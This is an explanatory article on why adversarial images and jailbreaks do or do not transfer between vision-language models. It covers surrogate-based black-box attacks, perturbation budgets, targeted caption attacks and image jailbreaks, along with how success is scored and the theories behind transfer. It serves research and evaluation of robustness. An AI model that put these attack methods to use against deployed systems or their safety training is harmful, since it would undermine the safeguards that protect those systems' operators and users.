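# What determines whether adversarial inputs transfer between multimodal models

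## What does it mean for an adversarial input to transfer?

An adversarial input is text, an image or a sound that someone has altered so that an AI model misreads it or misbehaves. Its maker normally builds it using one model, and it transfers if it also works on a model that was not used to make it. Transfer matters because many companies keep the inner workings of their models private. An attacker who cannot study a private model directly can build an input using an open one and hope that it works on both. Among multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text, some adversarial inputs transfer and others work only on the model they were built on.

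### Perturbations, budgets and access

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that leads a network to a wrong output. It illustrates this with the usual example, a photograph of a panda. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, labels the photograph correctly. After someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, the classifier names something else.

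Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to choose the changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap way of doing so. Engineers train a network with a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and with the gradient of that loss, which shows how the number would change if each quantity moved a little. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

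η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss, ε the size of the step and η the perturbation to add to the image. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why a tiny step is enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn. n grows with the number of pixels, while ε stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and that many invisible changes, all shifting the output in the same direction, can add up to a large shift.

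The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that an experiment allows. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, write it as a limit on the distance between the clean and the adversarial image, ‖x_clean − x_adv‖ₚ ≤ ε. With the most common distance measure, the limit applies to each colour value separately. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a common budget of 16/255 lets each value change by up to 16, or about 6% of the range. A larger budget makes an attack easier to carry out but also easier to notice.

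Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker with white-box access can read them, but one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. The black-box attacker can instead build the attack on a surrogate model, such as one that anyone can download, and then try the result on the target. Some attackers also send the target many queries and use its answers to refine the input. Part of the input's success then comes from those answers, so its success rate overstates pure transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) excludes such queries and studies the zero-query case, in which the attacker finishes the input before sending anything to the target.

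An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose beforehand. A universal attack is a single perturbation or text string that works across many inputs to the attacked model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, distinguish universality from transfer, which is success on different models. A universal attack doesn't necessarily transfer, since an image that makes one model obey a hundred different requests can have no effect on another.

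### How images and text enter a model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text. Most such models have a vision encoder f, which turns the image I into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector M, which maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and a language model L, which produces the output from the mapped vectors and the text prompt T. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the output is y = L(M(f(I)), T).

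Gemma 3, an open model from Google, is one example, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its dimensions. Software first resizes the user's image to 896 by 896 pixels, the size the encoder requires. The encoder divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then gives the remaining 256 vectors the width that the language model requires, and they enter the prompt as visual tokens alongside the text tokens.

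Other developers handle the same steps differently. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) cut a large image into as many as 12 tiles of 384 by 384 pixels, add a thumbnail of the whole, and pass each tile through the encoder separately. In Qwen3-VL, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the projector is a small two-layer network that merges each square of four neighbouring vectors into one token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the developers started from a published encoder and trained it further on images of varying resolution. They then trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, and then all the parts together on about a trillion. Because of this training, the encoder inside Qwen3-VL differs from the public one it started as, and an attacker who downloads the public version will find it hard to tell from outside how similar the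 two still are.

With this layout, an attacker can target either the whole model or only its vision encoder. An end-to-end attack runs the optimisation through the whole model, from the output text back to the pixels. An encoder attack targets only the vision encoder's output, which takes far less computing and requires no access to a language model. Zhang and colleagues point out that for an encoder attack to transfer, the perturbation must disturb the target's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate in patch size or training data. The disturbance must then pass through the target's projector and language model and still change the text.

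A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the model looks up a vector for each. The list in Google's Gemma 4 has about 262,000 entries. An attacker can make a barely visible change to an image by moving a colour value one step in 255, but text has no equivalent because a token can only be replaced with a different token. The attacker can still use gradients to choose which replacements to try, but then has to test them. Tokenizers also differ between model families, so a string tuned token by token on one model may be split into a different sequence of tokens on another.

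*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) defines early fusion as a design in which one operation turns every kind of input into tokens in a shared space from the start, with no independent, frozen encoder. Chameleon (2024) does this with discrete image tokens. As *MoMa* (2024) describes it, a learned image tokenizer converts a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and these codes share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the text tokens. A single transformer then learns to predict both.

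The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no image codebook either. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) says this version also replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of the larger Gemma 4 models with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, which feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model. Google trained this version from scratch.

A model built without a separate image encoder can still learn to do an encoder's work. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave this Gemma model the same photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones, and compared its internal vectors for the image at every layer. Up to layer 12 of 48, the vectors hardly changed with the caption. Their similarity, measured by centred kernel alignment, was close to the maximum of 1.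 The early layers had in effect become an encoder that ignores the text. But this encoder developed inside one model, so an attacker has no separate public copy of it to practise on.

### CLIP and its relatives

Most other models do have a public relative, and the lineage goes back to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which were trained together and produce vectors of the same length. At each step, the networks had to identify the real pairs among all possible combinations of image and text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training pulled the vectors of each real pair towards the same direction and pushed apart those of the mismatched combinations,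 of which there were more than a billion. As a result, the vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" point in roughly the same direction.

An encoder like this suits vision-language models well because its vectors already line up with language, so a small projector can connect it to a language model. OpenAI also published CLIP's weights. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) describes how LLaVA-1.5, which attack researchers use often, feeds CLIP's output through a small network into the language model Vicuna. The same paper covers SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, which keeps the two encoders but uses a loss that takes less compute and trains on four billion image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million. Qwen3-VL starts from the next version, SigLIP 2, as does LFM2-VL, a family of small models that the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) presents.

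Some of these models are more closely related than their separate training runs suggest. OpenCLIP is an independent replication of OpenAI's CLIP, and one widely used version was trained on two billion image-caption pairs from the public LAION-2B dataset. But *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the dataset's compilers had used OpenAI's CLIP to filter it. The data used to train that version of OpenCLIP therefore reflects the original CLIP's scores for how well captions match images.

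Developers seem to reuse the same public encoders more for convenience than out of technical need. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder. In its experiments, which trained a range of models from scratch on common data with equal total computing, an encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one trained in advance. The language part of these models had at most 6.4 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether released encoders benefit from the extra data used to train them. Still, Kimi K3, a prominent recent model, already has an encoder trained jointly from scratch. If more developers do the same, attackers will learn less about new systems from public encoders than they do about current ones.

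### Three things an attacker may want

Papers on transfer often report a single success rate, but they can count very different outcomes as success. The easiest to achieve is a wrong description. In this untargeted attack, the attacker shows the model a perturbed photograph and accepts any error. Zhang and colleagues count the attack as transferred if the target model's answer differs from the correct one. Models also make mistakes on clean images, so this rate means little without the error rate on the unperturbed photographs.

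A more ambitious attacker wants the model to describe a particular other image. Zhao and colleagues started with a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado, which the model BLIP-2 described correctly. They perturbed it to make the model describe a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911, and BLIP-2 reported a pencil drawing of a sports car. One of their methods uses an image generator to draw the target description, then adjusts the original picture, within the budget, until a surrogate encoder gives the two pictures nearly the same vector. They measure success by how closely the model's reply matches the target text in meaning. A reply that mentions a sports car but not a Porsche gets partial credit, so results depend on how close a match a study requires.

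The remaining goal is a jailbreak, which means making the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to raise the probability that a model would give harmful and useful answers to a list of harmful requests, and used another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade the replies for both qualities. A garbled reply fails this test, as does a fluent reply that only misdescribes the image. An attack that makes a model mistake an armchair for a sports car may not affect its refusals, so even if that attack transfers, an image jailbreak may not.

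### From early successes to a puzzle

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", also showed that they transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled one network made a network trained on the other half err on 5.9% of images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors on under 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues linked the effect to broad directions that different networks share. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used transfer to attack remote systems. They sent synthetic inputs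 to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and built adversarial images on the substitute. MetaMind's classifier got 84% of them wrong. Error rates were higher for classifiers hosted by Amazon (96%) and Google (89%). A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to any kind of machine-learning classifier. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open language models to find text strings that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

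In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open vision-language models. The images worked on every model they were made to attack but on almost no others. Earlier results had suggested that image jailbreaks would transfer too. Adversarial images had transferred between classifiers for a decade, and text jailbreaks had recently transferred to closed systems. In the same year as those text jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues had used CLIP and a similar model to make images that led LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 to describe scenes the researchers had chosen.

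## How is transfer measured, and why do published rates differ so much?

These early results disagree partly because the studies counted different things. Zhao and colleagues measured how close a description came to the intended one, while Schaeffer and colleagues looked for harmful and useful answers. But rates also differ widely for the same attack on the same model. Published success rates for M-Attack against GPT-4o range from 6% to 95%, depending mostly on how the researchers scored the replies.

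### The caption test

Most recent studies of targeted image attacks use a version of the test that *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied to M-Attack. M-Attack matches an altered picture to an intended image, as Zhao and colleagues did, but on several open vision encoders at once. The target model then describes the altered picture and the intended image, and a second language model, the judge, rates how similar the two descriptions are in meaning from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold.

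The judge's instructions assign scores between 0.3 and 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or leave out details, and a score of 1 only to nearly identical descriptions. Li and colleagues set their threshold at 0.3, so a shared theme was enough. If the intended image showed a child eating cake, a caption about a party might pass.

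Later papers mostly use a threshold of 0.5, which requires the same subject. Examples are *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues also repeated their tests at stricter thresholds. Their own attack succeeded against GPT-4o 92.5% of the time at 0.5, 54.3% at 0.8 and 20.6% at 0.9. The strongest rival, MPCAttack, succeeded 87.9% of the time at 0.5 but only 11.0% at 0.9. A lenient threshold can therefore hide differences in how much of the intended image an attack conveys.

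The choice of threshold can even change which attack does better. On 1,000 images against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Li and colleagues found that an older method, AnyAttack, beat M-Attack 21.1% to 19.4% at a threshold of 0.3, but M-Attack led 5.5% to 4.6% at 0.5. Both gaps are small, and neither attack worked well on this model.

Judges also tend to reuse the same few scores. In the same 1,000-image test, M-Attack's rate against GPT-4o was 61.4% at thresholds of both 0.4 and 0.5, so no description scored between those values. This clustering means the rate can depend on whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as a success. Jia and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5, while Wang and colleagues require a higher score.

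### Keyword matching

Li and colleagues used a second measure, the keyword matching rate. People wrote several keywords for each intended image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o looked for those words in the target model's caption and accepted close equivalents, such as "chew" for "bite". A caption meets the loosest of the three levels if it matches at least one keyword, the middle level if it matches more than half, and the strictest if it matches all of them.

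| Measure | Images | M-Attack's success against GPT-4o | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, threshold 0.3 | 100 | 95% | Li and colleagues |
| At least one keyword | 100 | 82% | Li and colleagues |
| More than half the keywords | 100 | 54% | Li and colleagues |
| All keywords | 100 | 13% | Li and colleagues |
| Judge, threshold 0.3 | 1,000 | 86.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Judge, threshold 0.5 | 1,000 | 61.4% | Li and colleagues |
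| Judge, threshold 0.9 | 1,000 | 5.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Judge, threshold 0.5 | 1,000 | 68.1% | Wang and colleagues |

The first two rows imply that at least 13 of the 100 images passed the judge even though GPT-4o's caption matched none of the keywords. But the judge doesn't always produce the higher success rate. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M-Attack scored 29% with the judge and 31% with the loosest keyword level.

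Keywords show more clearly what the model described, but the result depends on which words were chosen, and writing them takes time. Li and colleagues didn't write them for their 1,000-image test. A new attack can also look like an improvement by one measure but not the other. The attack in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had the highest success rate on all four target models when measured with a judge and a threshold of 0.3. When measured by keywords, it was about level with an older attack on one of them, Llama 4 Maverick.

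Both measures detect only the intended content, so they miss other damage. Li and colleagues examined failed attacks on Gemini 2.0 by an earlier method, SSA-CWA, and found that 75% of the replies were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". A study of untargeted attacks might have counted many of those replies as successes, because they did not describe the original image properly.

### How far judges agree

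*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) checked its judge model against three people, who assessed 300 replies from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without seeing the judge's decisions. By majority vote, they counted 77.7% of the replies as successes, while the judge counted 79.3%. The majority verdict matched the judge's on 93.7% of replies, which is good evidence that the caption test measures roughly what it should.

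Two judge models can agree closely on how to rank results and still produce different success rates when success is defined by a fixed threshold. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), which tests a better starting point for existing attacks, compares scores from Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra on 36,000 pairs of captions. The scores had a correlation of 0.937, so the two judges ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. But GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.116 higher on average, which pushed many borderline cases over the 0.5 threshold. The better starting point raised the average score by the same amount with both judges, but the gain in success rate depended on the judge, because GPT-6.1 Terra already counted most pairs as successes and left fewer failures to convert. Publishing the average score beside the success rate would help readers notice this.

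Smaller checks suggest that judges agree more on simple verdicts than on graded ones. In *XSPA* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini scored 60 captions on a 30-point scale. GPT-4's scores averaged 3.3 points higher, and the two models' agreement was 0.30 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. The same two models agreed on 93% of answers to questions about images. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, four judge models assessed whether replies matched the image, and pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of 100 examples.

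### Scoring jailbreaks

A jailbreak has no intended caption to compare the reply with, so researchers need a different test. The simplest is to search the reply for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as a success if none appear. But a reply can lack those phrases and still be useless to the attacker.

A graded judge deals with this by checking the content of the reply. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used one called StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4o mini receives the original harmful request and the reply, then scores the reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). They report that weaker judges often counted a reply as a jailbreak just because the model hadn't refused, and so greatly overestimated transfer.

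Another complication is that language models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero doesn't always prevent this, and some versions of GPT-4 still gave varying replies. Angell and colleagues therefore drew ten replies to every prompt. With s₁ to s₁₀ as the judge's scores, they calculated two quantities:

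strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

Suppose a target model refuses nine times, scoring 0 each time, and then gives an answer that scores 0.9. The jailbreak's strength, which is the average score, is 0.09, but its success, which is the highest score, is 0.9. Angell and colleagues set the success threshold on the target model at 0.5, so this prompt would count as transferring.

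Success rates can differ widely even when the judge and the model are the same, because papers can count attempts differently. If a model complies on 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One paper could therefore correctly report 10% and another 65% for the same attack. Which rate is relevant depends on whether an attacker can keep trying or has only one chance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing success rates that don't measure the same thing.

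### What a comparison has to hold fixed

The choice of images can change the measured rate substantially. Jia and colleagues tested their attack, which develops the same idea as M-Attack, on six closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its average success rate was 85.5% on 100 pairs of images and 75.0% on 1,000. If the true rate is 75%, chance alone moves the result on 100 pairs by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. Averaging over six models doesn't remove this error if all six are tested on the same pairs.

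Jia and colleagues had also chosen some of the attack's settings by their results on 100 pairs, which could have inflated the higher figure. But the main cause of the drop was probably that the 100 pairs were easier, because the two rival attacks dropped about as much, from 69.0% to 58.9% and from 63.8% to 53.7%. Their attack's lead over the better rival hardly changed, at 16.5 points on 100 pairs and 16.1 on 1,000. Comparisons between attacks on the same pairs therefore seem more reliable than the rates themselves.

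The choice of surrogates can matter as much as the attack method. When Wang and colleagues ran M-Attack with its original three CLIP encoders as surrogates, it succeeded against the open model InternVL3-78B 43.1% of the time. Adding two more surrogates, one of them from the InternVL3 family, raised the rate to 66.1%. The gain on five other open models was between 7 and 12 percentage points.

Papers that describe the same set-up can still report different results. Jia and colleagues also report giving M-Attack those five surrogates, with the same budget, number of pairs and nominal threshold. Yet their rate against InternVL3-78B was 44.0%, close to what Wang and colleagues found with three. Slightly different captioning prompts are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between the papers' five-surrogate rates, since their results for MPCAttack on this model differ by less than one point.

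The effect of the perturbation budget depends on the target. When Li and colleagues halved M-Attack's budget from 16/255 to 8/255, its success rate fell from 95% to 82% against GPT-4o and from 29% to 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A table can also include attacks that don't keep to the same limit. Jia and Wang each include AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator and doesn't keep to their limit of 16/255.

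Success rates can differ widely between models from the same company, so the company's name isn't enough to identify the target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded 68.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 23.0% against GPT-5.4. Newer versions aren't always harder to attack. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues ran their attack on models newer than those in their main test. Its success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on three GPT-5.6 models, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

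A transfer rate should be compared with a baseline measured without an attack. For the caption test, the baseline comes from describing the original picture and scoring that description against the intended image, since two photographs can share a subject by chance. Li and colleagues' main results don't include this baseline, but one weak attack gives a rough estimate of it. Zhao and colleagues' AttackVLM matched at least one keyword on 8% of images against GPT-4o at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Because the rate didn't grow with the budget, it probably reflects chance overlap. With a judge and a threshold of 0.5, chance seems to contribute almost nothing, since the weakest attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison never exceeded 0.4%. For jailbreaks, the baseline is how often the model answers the plain harmful request without an attack.

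### A checklist for reading a transfer table

- What counts as success: any wrong answer, the intended description, or a harmful and useful reply?
- Which judge scored the replies, at what threshold, and did people check a sample?
- How many images or prompts did the researchers use, and did they tune the attack on the same ones?
- How many replies did they draw for each input, and did they report the average or the best?
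- Did every attack have the same surrogates and perturbation budget?
- Which version of the target model did they test, and when?
- How often do unaltered inputs pass the same test?

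## Why do separately trained models share weaknesses?

Even when researchers measure success the same way, only some attacks transfer. Work after 2014 made Goodfellow and colleagues' idea of shared directions more precise and offered reasons why models should share them. Most of the experiments used old image classifiers, so their success rates are only of historical interest, but researchers tested parts of the theory on vision-language models in 2025 and 2026.

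### What a step on the surrogate does to the target

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage a small perturbation should do to a model it was not built on. Let gₛ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss for some image, and gₜ the gradient of the target's loss for the same image. If the perturbation can have a length of at most ε, the step that raises the surrogate's loss fastest is

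δ = ε · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

For a small step, the target's loss rises by roughly the dot product of that step and the target's own gradient:

Δℓₜ ≈ δ · gₜ = ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise is the budget times the size of the target's gradient times the cosine, which measures how well the gradients align. An attacker with white-box access to the target would perturb the input along gₜ and get a rise of ε‖gₜ‖, so the cosine is the fraction of that rise the transferred attack achieves.

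If an image has only two pixels, the budget is 0.1 and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), then the gradient's length is 5 and the step is (0.06, 0.08). If the target's gradient is (10, 0), this step raises its loss by 0.06 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.6, compared with 1.0 for a white-box attack. If the target's gradient is (8, −6), which has the same length but is at right angles to the surrogate's, the loss doesn't change. If the target's gradient is (1, 0), its cosine with the surrogate's is 0.6, as it was for the first target, but the loss rises by only 0.06 because this target is a tenth as sensitive to small changes.

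In a real image, the cosine between two models' gradients can be much lower and still matter. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. If the gradients have a cosine of only 0.1, a step along one model's gradient still does nearly 40 times as much damage to the other model as typical random noise of the same length.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, using simple and complex versions of each kind of classifier. The more closely the surrogate's and target's gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Among classifiers of the same kind, those with smaller gradients were harder to fool.

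Simple surrogates also produced attacks that transferred better, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. A complex classifier's loss depends more on the particular data it was trained on, so an attack may reach a peak in the surrogate's loss that doesn't exist in the target's. The main findings held for classifiers that detect Android malware.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between alignment and transfer in models that match images with captions. The surrogate was a version of CLIP, and the targets were a CLIP with a different type of image network and two less closely related models, ALBEF and TCL. The researchers built perturbations on real photographs, on random noise and on the average of all the images in a dataset, then added each perturbation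 to real photographs.

All three kinds of perturbation worked on the surrogate. Those built without a real photograph lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, where the gradients were also less aligned, than on the related CLIP model. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of an attack's direction comes from the surrogate and depends little on the picture. Their attack estimates this part from a nearly blank image and subtracts it, which they report improves transfer. Three targets are too few to establish a general rule, but the improvement from subtraction is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

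The gradients of ordinary classifiers also seem to have a large model-specific part. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradients of up to 30 classifiers and found that they increasingly cancelled out until the attack stalled. Optimisation methods that favour agreement between the gradients avoided this problem.

### Why smoothness matters

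The formula uses the gradients at a single point, but an attack moves away from that point. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train groups of networks with fewer shared weaknesses, shows that perpendicular gradients don't guarantee low transfer. Two networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where their answers change, can zigzag in different directions and still run close together, so that a perturbation that crosses one also crosses the other.

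The formula is more accurate when the gradient changes slowly. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the formula's error is then at most βε²/2. In the example with a target gradient of (10, 0), the error is at most 0.1 if β is 20, so the loss rises by between 0.5 and 0.7. If β is 200, the error can be as large as 1.0, and the loss could do anything from fall by 0.4 to rise by 1.6. Alignment therefore predicts transfer better between smooth models.

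*TRS* trained groups of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and attacked each group with perturbations of up to about 2.5/255. Training that only made the networks' gradients perpendicular left the group with 0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on large gradients at each training image raised accuracy to 15.7%, and applying the penalty to the largest gradients anywhere near the image raised it to 50.5%. But these were white-box attacks on the whole group, and smoother networks are harder to attack regardless of transfer, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer.

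### Shared adversarial subspaces

An image usually has many adversarial directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many of them two models share. They proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the gradient, which allows at most 44 directions when α is 0.15.

In one experiment with two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, 15 perturbations fooled the surrogate and only 2 of them transferred. An attacker is more likely to find a transferable perturbation by chance when the models share a larger space of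 them.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far each image was from the models' decision boundaries. For most pairs of models, this distance was larger than the gap between the two boundaries, so an attack should transfer if it goes far enough past the surrogate's boundary. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, only widened the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63. Reaching the surrogate's boundary took a perturbation of length 1.64, so perturbations of length 5 could easily cross both.

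Two models can both be easy to fool without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by training a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s. At first, more than 60% of attacks transferred. They then altered two central pixels so that the values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Only the quadratic classifier could use the product of the two values. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. The experiment shows that transfer depends on which patterns the models have learned, although the data were artificial and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has this property.

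### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models share weaknesses because those weaknesses come from the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker alters every image within the allowed limit. Some useful features are fragile. These faint patterns help to tell cats from dogs, but tiny changes to an image can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so networks use these patterns too, and networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones.

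To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network misread it, then changed the label to match the mistake. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

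The researchers also trained five network designs on altered images made with one surrogate, ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks on ResNet-50 transferred to normally trained networks of that design. The theory predicts this if the designs differ in how many of ResNet-50's fragile features they learn.

Gabriel Goh objected that some robust features could have leaked into the random labels, and he showed that a network could get slight accuracy from them. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version in which they gave all images of a given class the same wrong label. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7% right. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use fragile features at all. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so their theory can't explain every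 attack. But Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer, and a network couldn't learn to classify from them, which supports the theory's explanation of transfer.

A later objection from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) matters more for multimodal models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they found that fragile features from ordinary classifiers are of little use to models trained in other ways, including by contrastive learning, the approach CLIP applies to images and captions. They consider these features shortcuts specific to one kind of training, so one might expect attacks built on ordinary classifiers to transfer poorly to CLIP.

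### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

Targeted attacks transfer poorly, but a small change to the surrogate's training helps a great deal. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built targeted attacks on versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of different sizes, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Xception is a convolutional classifier like the surrogate, while ViT is a transformer classifier.

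| Perturbation length in the surrogate's training | Success on Xception | Success on ViT | Success on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 45.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A slightly robust network relies less on the most fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to change patterns that more networks use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports this explanation, arguing that fragile and robust features depend on the same underlying patterns. Transfer success falls again when the surrogate becomes too robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that such a network stops using many of the fragile features that ordinary targets depend on, so attacks on it don't change those features. Smoothness may also contribute, and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) studies how it and gradient similarity jointly affect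 transfer.

### Interference between overlapping features

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, and it can do this by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because few features are active in an ordinary image. Networks can also learn thresholds that suppress it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how an attacker can get past these thresholds by slightly activating many overlapping features. If 100 features each have a strength of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.1 with the feature under attack, together they add 0.5 to its reading.

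Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predict in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks will transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way. Attacks on the input should transfer even if one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, because rotation leaves the overlaps unchanged. This does not apply to vectors inserted directly into a network.

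In one experiment, small networks learned from different random starting points to fit seven classes into two dimensions. When the classes' features occurred independently in the data, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the features in pairs raised the rate to 33%. When a single circular pattern governed which features occurred together, the networks arrived at nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. In networks with a separate dimension for each class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

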